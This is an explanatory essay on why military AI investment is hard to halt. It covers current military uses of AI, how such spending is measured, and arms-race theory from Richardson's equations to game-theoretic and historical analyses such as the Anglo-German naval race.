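# Why military AI investment is hard to halt: arms races between major powers and advantages for smaller states

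## What military AI is and what halting investment would mean

Military artificial intelligence is software that does military work that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as reading satellite images, suggesting what to attack, steering a drone or planning a campaign. Armed forces have had simple versions for decades. The United States and China now invest heavily in much more capable ones, and Britain, Israel and Ukraine, among others, develop or use them too. Many governments say that they fear an arms race in this technology but keep investing in it.

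At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves when their adversaries may not. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, which he saw as a reason both to develop AI and to keep working on rules for it. According to the Reuters report, carried by Dawn, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding list of 20 principles, but the United States and China did not. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, later counted 40 endorsements, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document. Fear of rivals only partly explains that drop, since several delegates blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies.

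Governments that stay outside such declarations often share their language. In its November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), Beijing called for international governance of military AI and took the position that it "must remain under human control at all times" (quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*). Britain is in a similar position to the Dutch. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a new government that has committed further to its AI ambitions.

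Industry influence may also make investment hard to halt. Emile Ayoub, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that industry has become influential in national security policy, and that leading AI companies present heavy regulation as a security liability. If Ayoub is right, some investment would continue even if rivals slowed down.

### What armed forces use AI for

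Much of what military AI does is sort intelligence. Drones, satellites and phones produce far more data than analysts can look at. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to build software that picks out people and objects in drone footage and satellite images. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, also draws on radar, infrared sensors, phone locations and social media. Military leaders credit Maven with greatly cutting the time it takes to find and strike a target, according to Toh and Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026). But in 2024 its algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly only about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). Those figures are two years old, so they are a poor guide to the current software.

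Military AI can also propose targets. In the 2026 war with Iran, the Pentagon has reportedly used AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations, locate the targets, rank them and assess whether a strike would be legal. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in court filings that became public in June 2026 that the system supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours.

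Software that steers a drone has to run on the drone itself. A pilot normally flies a small attack drone over a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Terminal guidance software steers the drone over the last stretch to its target without the radio link. Ukraine has developed drones with this software to get round Russian jamming. Results vary a lot, and Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones from American start-ups proved error-prone in Ukraine, hard to repair and easy to foil with fairly basic jamming.

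Armed forces also want one person to direct many drones at once. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's orders into the movements of a swarm. One successful team, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands into instructions that machines can follow.

In cyber operations, AI helps attackers find weak points in a network and break in. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, with Claude carrying out most of the steps. This was espionage rather than an act of war, but cyberattacks in war use some of the same techniques.

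Planning is the least visible of these uses. American forces have used Claude to simulate battlefield scenarios during the Iran war. In 2024, researchers at a Chinese military college in Shijiazhuang built an AI that acts as the top commander in large simulated wars. Armed forces also use AI to predict when equipment will need repair and to find bottlenecks in supply, which rarely come up in debates about killer robots.

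### How much a human decides

Specialists usually describe the human's role in a decision to fire as being in, on or out of the "loop". With a human in the loop, an operator must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes once the weapon is active. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so a supervised weapon can also be autonomous if it does not need the supervisor's approval to attack.

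Real weapons fit these categories only loosely. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on how people use a weapon as well as on how it is built. The Patriot missile system and the US Navy's close-in gun, both in service since the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could, but few people have them in mind when they worry about killer robots. Negotiators at the United Nations have spent a decade trying to define autonomous weapons and have agreed only on a rough characterisation.

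Horowitz and Kahn also divide a military operation into three stages: leaders decide to start it, staff choose targets, and operators use weapons against them. Software such as Maven helps staff choose targets. It is not a weapon, and a human decides whether to act on its proposals. A state could therefore give up all its autonomous weapons and still let software draft most of its target lists.

How well that human decision works as a check depends on time and pressure. Israeli forces in Gaza formally had a human in the loop, but the Brennan Center for Justice cites media investigations which found that they did not sufficiently check AI-recommended targets, partly because analysts were under immense pressure to approve them quickly. In the US, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban weapons that find and attack targets without human involvement. It requires senior officials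 to review whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and broad human decisions about where and how to use the weapon may be enough to pass that review.

### Drones, military AI and civilian AI

People who write about an AI arms race often add together three different kinds of spending. Drone spending buys uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles, many of which a person steers by remote control. Military AI spending buys software, models and the computers to run them, for uses ranging from missiles to supply management. Civilian AI investment is what companies spend on models and data centres for ordinary customers, though armed forces can also buy the resulting products.

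In its much-quoted fiscal 2026 request, the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, a figure that mixes spending on AI with spending on the vehicles that carry it. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) lists $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for maritime craft and $734 million for underwater craft, so vehicles account for about 88 per cent of the total. Toh and Ayoub point out that the total covers far more than the AI inside those vehicles, and that it leaves out AI in other weapons, in surveillance and in administration.

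In the fiscal 2027 requests, spending on drones is easier to separate from other military AI spending. Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that develops and fields drones and other uncrewed systems, would rise from $225 million to $55 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. A separate $29.5 billion plan, the "AI Arsenal", would pay for secure data centres and supercomputers, the government-technology news site FedScoop reported.

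Civilian investment in AI is much larger than military investment. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* puts expected AI spending worldwide at $3.3 trillion in 2027, up 32 per cent in a year, which implies about $2.5 trillion for 2026. The Pentagon's $13.4 billion request is roughly half of one per cent of the 2026 figure. Most of the civilian money will never be connected to war, but civilian investment produced the general models that the Pentagon is now adapting. In July 2025 the department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to develop military uses for them.

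AI is hard to count in a defence budget because it is a general-purpose technology, used across the economy as well as in war. Armies mostly do not list the AI in equipment such as radars as a separate item, so researchers have to use a proxy. Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026), in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, used federal contracts and found $7.2 billion that agencies had committed and $91.8 billion in potential value if every contract ran to its limit. The Pentagon held 98.9 per cent of the potential value. These figures cover contracts whose descriptions contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence", a method set out in Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026). This method would miss a drone contract whose description never mentions AI, and it would count the full value of a large contract with a small AI component.

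A contract's potential value does not reliably predict how much will be spent. In 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The partnership produced no effective prototype, and the Army later moved the work to the weapons company Anduril. That contract is one of the examples behind Toh and Ayoub's estimate that AI-related programmes could cost more than $75 billion. The Brennan Center's shorter explainer describes about the same sum as money the Pentagon has already allocated since 2016, which is a much stronger claim.

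Secrecy makes it harder to measure how fast American military AI spending is growing, and even the Pentagon does not know precisely. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon may classify some or all of their AI spending, and the department keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, found that the Pentagon's central research office has no legal power to certify the technology budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force. According to The Washington Times (2026), that office estimates that it knows of only 70 to 80 per cent of what the services are developing in AI and a few similar fields.

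### Four things "halting" could mean

A person who calls for a halt to military AI might want any of four things, and some are far harder than others.

Stopping research would mean that nobody develops the technology any further. This is the most demanding version of a halt, because the work that improves a military model also improves a civilian one, and private companies do much of it. It still has serious advocates, at least for the most capable general models, known as "frontier" AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on these models is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even complete restraint on frontier AI would leave many weapons unaffected, because the software on a drone is narrow and small, and Horowitz and Kahn doubt that large language models add much to autonomous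 weapons at present.

Stopping deployment would let research continue but keep the resulting systems out of military use. The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons is a weak version of this, because officials can reject individual weapons but are not required to reject a whole category. Suppliers can also try to impose limits, as Anthropic did when it asked the Pentagon not to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

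Banning one class of weapon is narrower still. States might agree, for example, never to use weapons that choose human targets by themselves, but carry on with everything else, including Maven and the data centres.

Slowing the growth of investment is the least demanding option, because a legislature can do it without any rival's agreement. It can vote for a smaller increase or require more testing before the armed forces buy a system. The United States has recently moved in the opposite direction on testing. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing.

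People who call a broad halt impossible generally mean that no major power will stop developing and paying for military AI while its rivals carry on. Brekelmans's dilemma is an example. Another is the complaint by Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, that the West has "lost deterrence" against China through too much regulation and bureaucracy, though his company has a commercial interest in this view. Martin and Kelly's argument is about states stopping together rather than alone, so both arguments could be right. Neither has much bearing on whether states could ban a single class of weapon or whether a parliament could trim next year's budget.

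### Arms races, deterrence and the strategy of the weak

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up weapons unusually fast, each mainly in response to the other. Britain and Germany did this with battleships before the First World War. A state may also increase its military spending quickly because it is already fighting, because a weapon has become cheap, or because its contractors lobby well, so observers cannot identify the cause from rapid growth alone.

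Officials do not always check whether an AI arms race exists. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first", which uses the phrase "in the AI arms race" in a passage about system architecture. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the memo treats the race as a settled fact, although nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning. Singh writes a personal newsletter and is hostile to the policy, but the objection is fair. Belief in a race can drive spending whether or not it is accurate.

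A security dilemma arises when a state's efforts to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. This can happen even if no one wants a war. For example, the Golden Dome, an American missile shield announced in 2025, will rely on AI to detect and counter incoming missiles. Americans see it as protection, but a government that relies on its own missiles to deter an American attack sees it as a threat, and an obvious response is to build more missiles.

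Deterrence means persuading an enemy not to attack by convincing it that an attack would fail or do it more harm than good. A state could in principle stop building up its forces once it had enough to deter an attack, but how much is enough depends on what the other side has, so deterrence can feed an arms race. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states as responding to growing risks by investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor, and a month later France announced plans for a larger arsenal.

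Those three ideas mostly concern rivals of similar strength. In an asymmetric strategy, a weaker side uses cheap or unexpected means that avoid the stronger side's strengths. Guerrilla warfare is the classic example. Guerrillas refuse open battle, which they would lose, and instead attack a convoy or a bridge, then scatter and hide among the population. Because they choose when and where to attack, the stronger army has to protect everything all the time.

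Suppose that a band of 20 guerrillas can destroy any one of 50 bridges, and that each bridge needs 30 guards. The army must post 1,500 soldiers to stop 20 people, and it must feed and pay them for as long as the band exists. The guerrillas may win the war without ever winning a battle, if the stronger side's government decides that the war is not worth continuing. A cheap drone that can reach any of a hundred airfields, refineries or power stations puts the defender in much the same position, without risking the lives of the people who launch it.

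## Why rivals keep arming, according to arms-race theory

Arms-race theory is about why rivals, usually of similar strength, keep building weapons when both would save money by stopping, and what might make them stop. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began developing the best-known mathematical version during the First World War. Most later work uses either his equations or simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

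### Richardson's equations

Richardson imagined two countries with arms x and y, and wrote an equation for how fast each one builds:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the speed at which the first country's arms grow. The term ky is its reaction to the rival. The more arms the rival has, the faster the first country builds, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows the buildup because the weapons a country already has are a burden on it. The last term, g, stands for grievances, meaning whatever would make the country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. It is negative if the country is content. In the second country's equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

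Richardson never specified what x and y measure. They could be budgets, warships or a general level of hostility. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020), the economist Ron Smith regards this as both a strength and a weakness, because the equations suit many different rivalries but are hard to prove wrong.

Arming stops when both rates are zero, which happens at

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

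Whether the countries ever settle there depends on ab − kl. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the condition by measuring each country's distance from the resting point. Call these distances X and Y. The grievances then drop out, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Eliminating Y gives

d²X/dt² + (a + b) dX/dt + (ab − kl) X = 0

The solutions contain terms that grow or shrink like e^(λt), where λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. This equation has two real roots, which add up to −(a + b), a negative number, and multiply to ab − kl. If ab > kl, both roots are negative and any disturbance dies away. If ab < kl, one root is positive and the disturbance grows exponentially.

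The condition also makes sense without calculus. Suppose the first country permanently adds one unit of arms. The second responds by eventually adding l/b units, and the first then adds another (k/a) × (l/b) units. If kl is smaller than ab, each country's increases get smaller every round and shrink toward zero.

The same grievances can lead to a stable level of arms or to unlimited growth, depending on how strongly each country reacts to the other. Suppose a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, with time in years. If k = l = 0.5, both countries settle at (10 + 5) / (1 − 0.25) = 20 units. If k = l = 1.2, kl is 1.44 and arming grows without limit. Two countries that start level then each add 0.2x + 10 units a year, where x is the amount each already has. At 20 units, each is still adding 14 a year. If they start from nothing, each has about 320 units after ten years.

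Countries with no grievances can also enter an arms race. When the grievance terms g and h are −10 and k and l stay at 1.2, both countries disarm if they both start below 50 units, but they arm without limit if they both start above 50. Richardson thought that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" was really defensiveness.

The brake on arming matters as much as the fear that drives it. If a new technology made arms so cheap to own that a and b fell from 1 to 0.4 for the calm pair, where k = l = 0.5, then ab would fall to 0.16, below kl at 0.25. The race would escalate without limit even though neither side had become more afraid. Cheap drones and software could plausibly have this effect.

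Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals rather than to the rival's total. That version always stabilizes, however strong the reaction, but arms races do happen, so he rejected it as a full description. It still suggests that a buildup is much easier to halt when governments only want to keep level than when they fear a rival's weapons in themselves.

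To test the equations, Richardson added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If the equations hold for two equal blocs, the yearly increase should rise in a straight line with the total. It did so almost perfectly, but the line has only four points. Smith also notes that the same exponential growth could come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, without any reaction to the other side, or from a shared fear of a third country.

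### The Anglo-German naval race

The usual historical example of an arms race is the one between the British and German navies before 1914. Under its navy laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany planned to have about two large warships for every three British ones. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, wanted a fleet strong enough to make Britain accept Germany as an equal empire, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Britain was slow to respond, and its naval planners worried more about France and Russia until after 1906. This fits poorly with a model in which each side reacts continuously to the other.

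In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own. Sandhaus explains in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this wiped out the British lead and gave Germany an opening. Germany built three large ships a year and then, under a 1908 law, four. In 1909 Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster and authorised four extra "contingency" dreadnoughts. The political scientist Samuel Huntington records in *Arms Races* (1958) that these fears later proved groundless.

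Germany lost the naval race well before the First World War. Britain's Liberal government raised taxes to pay for more ships, even though this led to a constitutional crisis, while the German government struggled increasingly to raise revenue. Critics in Germany argued that the army mattered more. The two governments held talks on limiting their fleets, including a visit to Berlin by the British war secretary in February 1912. But neither would accept a deal that put it at a disadvantage, and Tirpitz could block any compromise.

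The naval race between Britain and Germany eased after 1912 without a treaty, because Germany could not afford to win it and had more pressing rivals on land. Huntington writes that Tirpitz accepted a ratio of 16 British capital ships to 10 German ones, and that Germany went back to building up its army against France. Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany with 26. Germany had moved its effort from the navy to the army without arming any less overall.

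Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war. The 2015 entry holds that the race did not cause the decision to fight in 1914, though it left both countries hostile and suspicious. 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (2014) gives more weight to British fears of the German fleet and German fears of Russian arming.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

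Richardson described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theorists instead assume that governments reason about their choices, above all about what the other side will do. In the simplest games, two states choose at the same time whether to arm or hold back. The table shows one state's payoffs in two such games. Higher numbers are better, and the rival faces the same payoffs.

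| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| The state arms and its rival holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 |
| The state holds back and its rival arms | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming whatever its rival does. Arming gives it a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival arms. Both states therefore arm and get 1 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Trust does not solve the problem, because a government that knew its rival would hold back would still arm to get 5 instead of 3.

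Real rivals face each other year after year, so the threat of later arming can deter both from arming now. Suppose each state holds back until it sees the other arming, then arms permanently. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives the next round relative to this one. Holding back forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats unseen for n rounds gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in each round after, which is worth (5 − 4δ^n)/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^n, or δ^n ≥ 0.5.

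Restraint requires a δ (the weight a government gives to future payoffs) of at least 0.50 if the rival detects cheating after one round, about 0.79 if detection takes three rounds, and about 0.93 if it takes ten. When detection is slow, restraint is therefore possible only between governments that care a great deal about the future. This is a serious problem for military AI because a satellite photograph of a drone or a data centre does not show what software is running inside.

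Even detecting cheating early may not be enough to deter it. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that the repeated game assumes the cheated state can still retaliate. If the cheater can use its new weapons to conquer or permanently cripple its victim, it need not fear later punishment. The objection is weaker between nuclear powers, since a lead in drones or targeting software would not by itself eliminate the other side's nuclear missiles.

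In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, hunters who work together can catch a stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies the story to states that would all like to disarm together but fear being the only one to do so. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 5, arming alone at 3, mutual arming at 1, and restraint alone at 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is the better choice when 5p > 1 + 2p, so p must exceed one third.

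That threshold depends heavily on what happens to a state that disarms alone. If the payoff for that outcome is −10 instead of 0, p has to exceed about 85 per cent. Jervis thinks the harm a state would suffer from being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma, and that states which could survive being cheated can wait to see what a rival does. Americans argued about this before they built the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had a large enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

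The two games in the table differ only in whether a state would rather arm alone or see both sides hold back. In a stag hunt, each state prefers that both hold back, so governments that convince each other of their good intentions can stop arming, and neither then has a reason to start again. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would rather arm alone, so reassurance achieves nothing by itself. The two sides need inspections that can catch cheating early, or some way to reduce the benefit of arming alone.

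Officials do not always say which game they think they are in, and they can easily leave out the option that would show which it is. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if Britain built a line, if Russia did and if both did, but left out the case in which neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

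The dilemma that Brekelmans described at the A Coruña summit could be either game. It is a stag hunt if the governments there would stop once they were sure that Russia and China had. The answer may depend on what is being halted. An army that sees little use in weapons that choose human targets by themselves might gladly give them up if others did, but still want to be the only one with the best battle-planning software. Martin and Kelly's case for joint restraint on frontier AI also depends on whether winning alone is worthwhile.

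States also have difficulty reassuring their rivals. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985) compares three ways for a state to calm an arms race: acting first, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation. It examines how poor intelligence, deliberate deception and problems of control affect each one. A government that slows down first has to hope that its rival notices, believes what it sees and can restrain its own armed forces.

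### Whether weapons look defensive

The security dilemma is much worse for some rivals than for others. Jervis explains the difference with two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is whether attacking or defending is cheaper and easier with the available weapons. The second is whether a state can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

Rivals are in the most danger when attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look the same. A state that only wants to be safe then has to buy what an aggressor would buy, and may do best to strike first. If defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, arming still alarms the neighbours, though a state needs only a modest force to feel safe. If attack has the advantage but the weapons look different, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying defensive weapons, though this is expensive, and can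 treat a neighbour's offensive purchases as a warning. States are safest when defence has the advantage and everyone can tell the weapons apart.

The British and German navies show how hard it can be to tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, but the same fleet could raid any coast and seize any colony. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the Germans also knew that in any quarrel Britain could hold their colonies and trade hostage.

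Offensive and defensive uses of military AI are hard to tell apart. Software that helps an air-defence crew recognise incoming drones can be retrained on different images to help a drone target the crew. A tool that finds weak points in a network is useful to both defenders and attackers. Inspectors could count the launchers on a base, but a software update might change what the weapons do soon after the inspection. Exceptions include a ship's close-in gun, which has a short range and an obviously defensive purpose, and software that predicts engine failures, which threatens nobody directly, although it does keep more bombers flying.

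It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. The answer probably differs between a cheap drone sent against a refinery, a cyberattack and an attempt to take a city. Governments' beliefs may matter more than the true answer, since they buy weapons and plan campaigns based on those beliefs. If AI has made attack only a little easier but generals think it has made it much easier, they will behave as they would in the most dangerous of Jervis's four situations.

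### When arming is the right choice

An arms race can be expensive for both sides without being a mistake. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself in its situation. If it is, Glaser considers it rational even if it provokes a war, because the alternatives are worse. A build-up poorly matched to the situation makes the state less safe. Glaser calls this suboptimal arming and thinks races of this kind are the ones that make war unnecessarily likely.

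A state that wants only security may have good reason to arm if attack is easier than defence, if a rival is overtaking it, or if a new technology has made its lead in older weapons worthless. Britain had at least the last of these reasons after 1906. Germany's naval build-up, however, looks suboptimal. Tirpitz had reasoned that Britain would not risk a fight that left it exposed to France and Russia, but the build-up pushed Britain towards both countries.

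Under Glaser's distinction, a state in a rational race cannot safely stop unless its rival stops too or its circumstances change, while a state in a suboptimal race would be better off stopping even if its rival carried on. Much of the argument over military AI depends on which kind of race the United States and China are in, although people usually argue as if the existence of a race settled the question.

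The effect of arming also depends on the rival's motives. According to *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024), the standard prescription for a "greedy" state, one that wants more than security, is to deter it with military strength. But more strength may frighten an insecure rival into arming further. A government often cannot tell which kind of rival it faces, and may have to buy weapons before it finds out.

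Arms races can happen even without uncertainty. In Fearon's model, two states arm even though they know everything about each other's aims, costs and arsenals. In each period, both decide whether to build one unit of arms, and then whether to attack. The weapons last for ever. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many units as the defender, so a high m favours defence.

If conquest is worth enough to them and building costs little enough, both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. If an attacker needs m times the defender's force to win, that level is the smallest whole number greater than 1/(m − 1). Both states stop at one unit if m is 3, two if it is 2, three if it is 1.5, and eleven if it is 1.1. The level grows without limit as m approaches 1.

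Secrecy has a similar effect. Suppose an attacker needs twice the defender's force but can add three units before anyone notices. By the same arithmetic, each side now needs four units to feel safe instead of two. Software might allow very large hidden increases in force, because a state could improve thousands of drones at once without building new ones.

Fearon is pessimistic about arms control as a way to prevent a build-up. In the model, no agreement can hold below the first safe level, because either side could break it and win. An agreement could still help both sides monitor each other more closely, which lowers the level of arms they need, or help them reduce their arms together when they have more than necessary. A build-up between equals is not dangerous in itself, though the prospect of paying for one can tempt states to fight immediately. If the states are unequal, the weaker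 may eventually fail to keep up, and the stronger may then attack or make demands.

Fearon's model, from a 2011 draft, fits durable weapons such as battleships better than it fits AI. Fearon acknowledges that it ignores the cost of maintaining weapons. AI systems also go out of date quickly, so a state has to keep spending on new ones just to maintain its position, and the level of arms it needs to be safe may keep changing.

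Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that easier attack leaves states worse off only up to a point, whereas most scholars assume it always does. In their model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When defence has a large advantage, a small force is enough to deter attack, so states can keep the peace with little military spending. As attack gets easier, they have to spend more to deter each other. But when attack becomes very easy, war breaks out and ends quickly. Being the attacker then matters more than having an extra soldier, so states spend less on arms, and the winner has no rival left to arm against. Average welfare is therefore lowest between these two extremes and rises again as attack becomes very easy.

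One of their examples is Japan, where more than a century of civil war ended after three successive leaders learned to take and hold large territories, and the prosperous Edo period followed. Bressler and colleagues stress that a strong defensive advantage is still best. They also stress that leaders have often expected a quick war and got a long one, as Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. The benefit also depends on one state absorbing the other, so the result is a poor guide to the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and could not absorb each other. The present rivalry seems closer to the middle of their curve, where peace lasts but is expensive.

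### More weapons or better ones

Huntington distinguished races in quantity, in which each side adds more of the same weapons, from races in quality, in which each side replaces its weapons with better ones. He thought races in quantity were more likely to end in war, because they take a growing share of each country's resources. A new type of weapon can partly cancel a country's existing lead, as the dreadnought did.

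Innovation tends to help the side with fewer weapons, at least for a while. In 1861 France had fifteen ironclad warships built or under construction and Britain had seven, although Britain had far more ships overall. But Britain had the industry to catch up once it decided to, and by 1866 it had nineteen ironclads to France's thirteen.

Huntington listed thirteen arms races since 1840, twelve of which had ended when he wrote. In a 1987 reprint, the editors classified five of the twelve as ending in war, three as ending through arms control and four as petering out. The five that ended in war lasted about five years on average and the four that petered out about twenty, which fits Huntington's view that the danger is greatest early on. But a war also cuts an arms race short, so some of that difference would appear even if long races were no safer. Seven of the twelve ended without a war, which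 is perhaps more important for judging whether states can stop.

Today's rivals are racing in both quantity and quality. Armies buy drones mostly for quantity, since they want large numbers of cheap machines and lose them quickly. Military AI spending mostly improves quality, because it aims to produce software that improves detection or speeds up decisions. Civilian AI investment also raises the quality of what armies can buy, although most of the companies involved are competing with other companies rather than with another country's armed forces.

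Races in quality may work differently. In the political scientist Vally Koubi's model of military technology races, each side's research effort depends on whether it is ahead or behind. Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, whose 1999 argument Smith summarises, thought Richardson's approach would stop working for weapons with increasing returns, where each extra dollar achieves more than the one before. The leader in such a technology tends to pull further ahead, and the weaker side looks for another method, such as terrorism. Several stable outcomes may be possible, so a treaty might move both sides from an expensive one to a cheap one, which is more hopeful than Fearon's model. AI could have increasing returns, because good software costs a lot to develop and very little to copy.

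### Three explanations for a build-up

The strategist Barry Buzan offered three explanations of why states build up arms. In the action-reaction model, states arm in response to each other. In the domestic structure model, pressures inside each country drive the spending. Under the technological imperative, technology advances independently and armed forces adopt each advance as it arrives. A later book, *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (Herring and Buzan, 1998), kept only action-reaction and domestic structure as full models. One reviewer saw it as an attempt to avoid the technological determinism of Buzan's earlier book.

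All three explanations predict rising budgets on both sides, so telling them apart requires more specific observations.

The action-reaction explanation would gain support if a country changed its spending soon after learning something new about a rival, and bought weapons suited to what it had learned. Cuts are better evidence than increases, because lobbies and new technology rarely produce them. If China visibly slowed its military AI work and the Pentagon's budget requests then fell, that would be hard to explain any other way. False alarms are also useful evidence. Britain authorised four extra dreadnoughts in response to a speed-up in German shipbuilding that was not happening, so it must have been reacting to its own beliefs about Germany, though people who wanted more ships had a strong reason to encourage those beliefs.

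If domestic structure is the main cause of arming, spending should continue after the rival drops out, and it should follow elections, contractors' interests and competition between the services more closely than intelligence reports. Huntington notes that the United States expanded its navy in the 1880s and 1890s without any apparent connection to what other powers were doing. German naval leaders kept defending their programme after Britain had plainly won. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, quoted by Smith, went further and argued that the histories of particular weapons make the action-reaction explanation look doubtful or even false. For military AI, a telling sign of domestic causes would be the Pentagon keeping a programme after its own tests had shown that the weapon would not work against China.

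The technological imperative would gain support if countries without serious rivals adopted military AI at about the same time as countries with dangerous ones, and if adoption everywhere followed improvements in price and performance. This explanation fits civilian AI investment best. Companies are spending trillions of dollars to win customers, and would probably continue even if the United States and China ended their rivalry. It explains less well how much of the resulting technology a government buys for its armed forces, which often turn down technology they could afford.

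These explanations can all be true of the same weapon, and each suggests a different way to halt it. If rivals are reacting to each other, they need an agreement. If contractors and officials are driving the spending, a parliament could cut it without an agreement. If armed forces are adopting whatever the civilian market produces, a government may only be able to choose which uses to forbid.

### How well the models fit

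Smith reports that most surveys have found only limited evidence that stable equations like Richardson's describe countries' military spending over time. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 showed a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons.

A failed test does not necessarily mean that Richardson's equations are wrong, because the result can change with the choices researchers make before running it. They must decide whether to count budgets or warheads, which exchange rate to use and how long to assume each country takes to respond. A researcher who tries enough combinations will probably find one that fits the equations. Even a good fit is hard to interpret, because the fatigue term could stand for the strain of military spending, the speed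 at which a country moves towards a target or the inertia of its bureaucracy.

Researchers have tested the games even less. Smith observes that game theorists tend to illustrate their models with historical examples rather than try to prove them wrong. The payoffs in the table above are invented, and no one can look up the real ones. Members of the same government can also disagree about the payoffs, as the German chancellors who wanted a naval agreement did with the admiral who blocked it.

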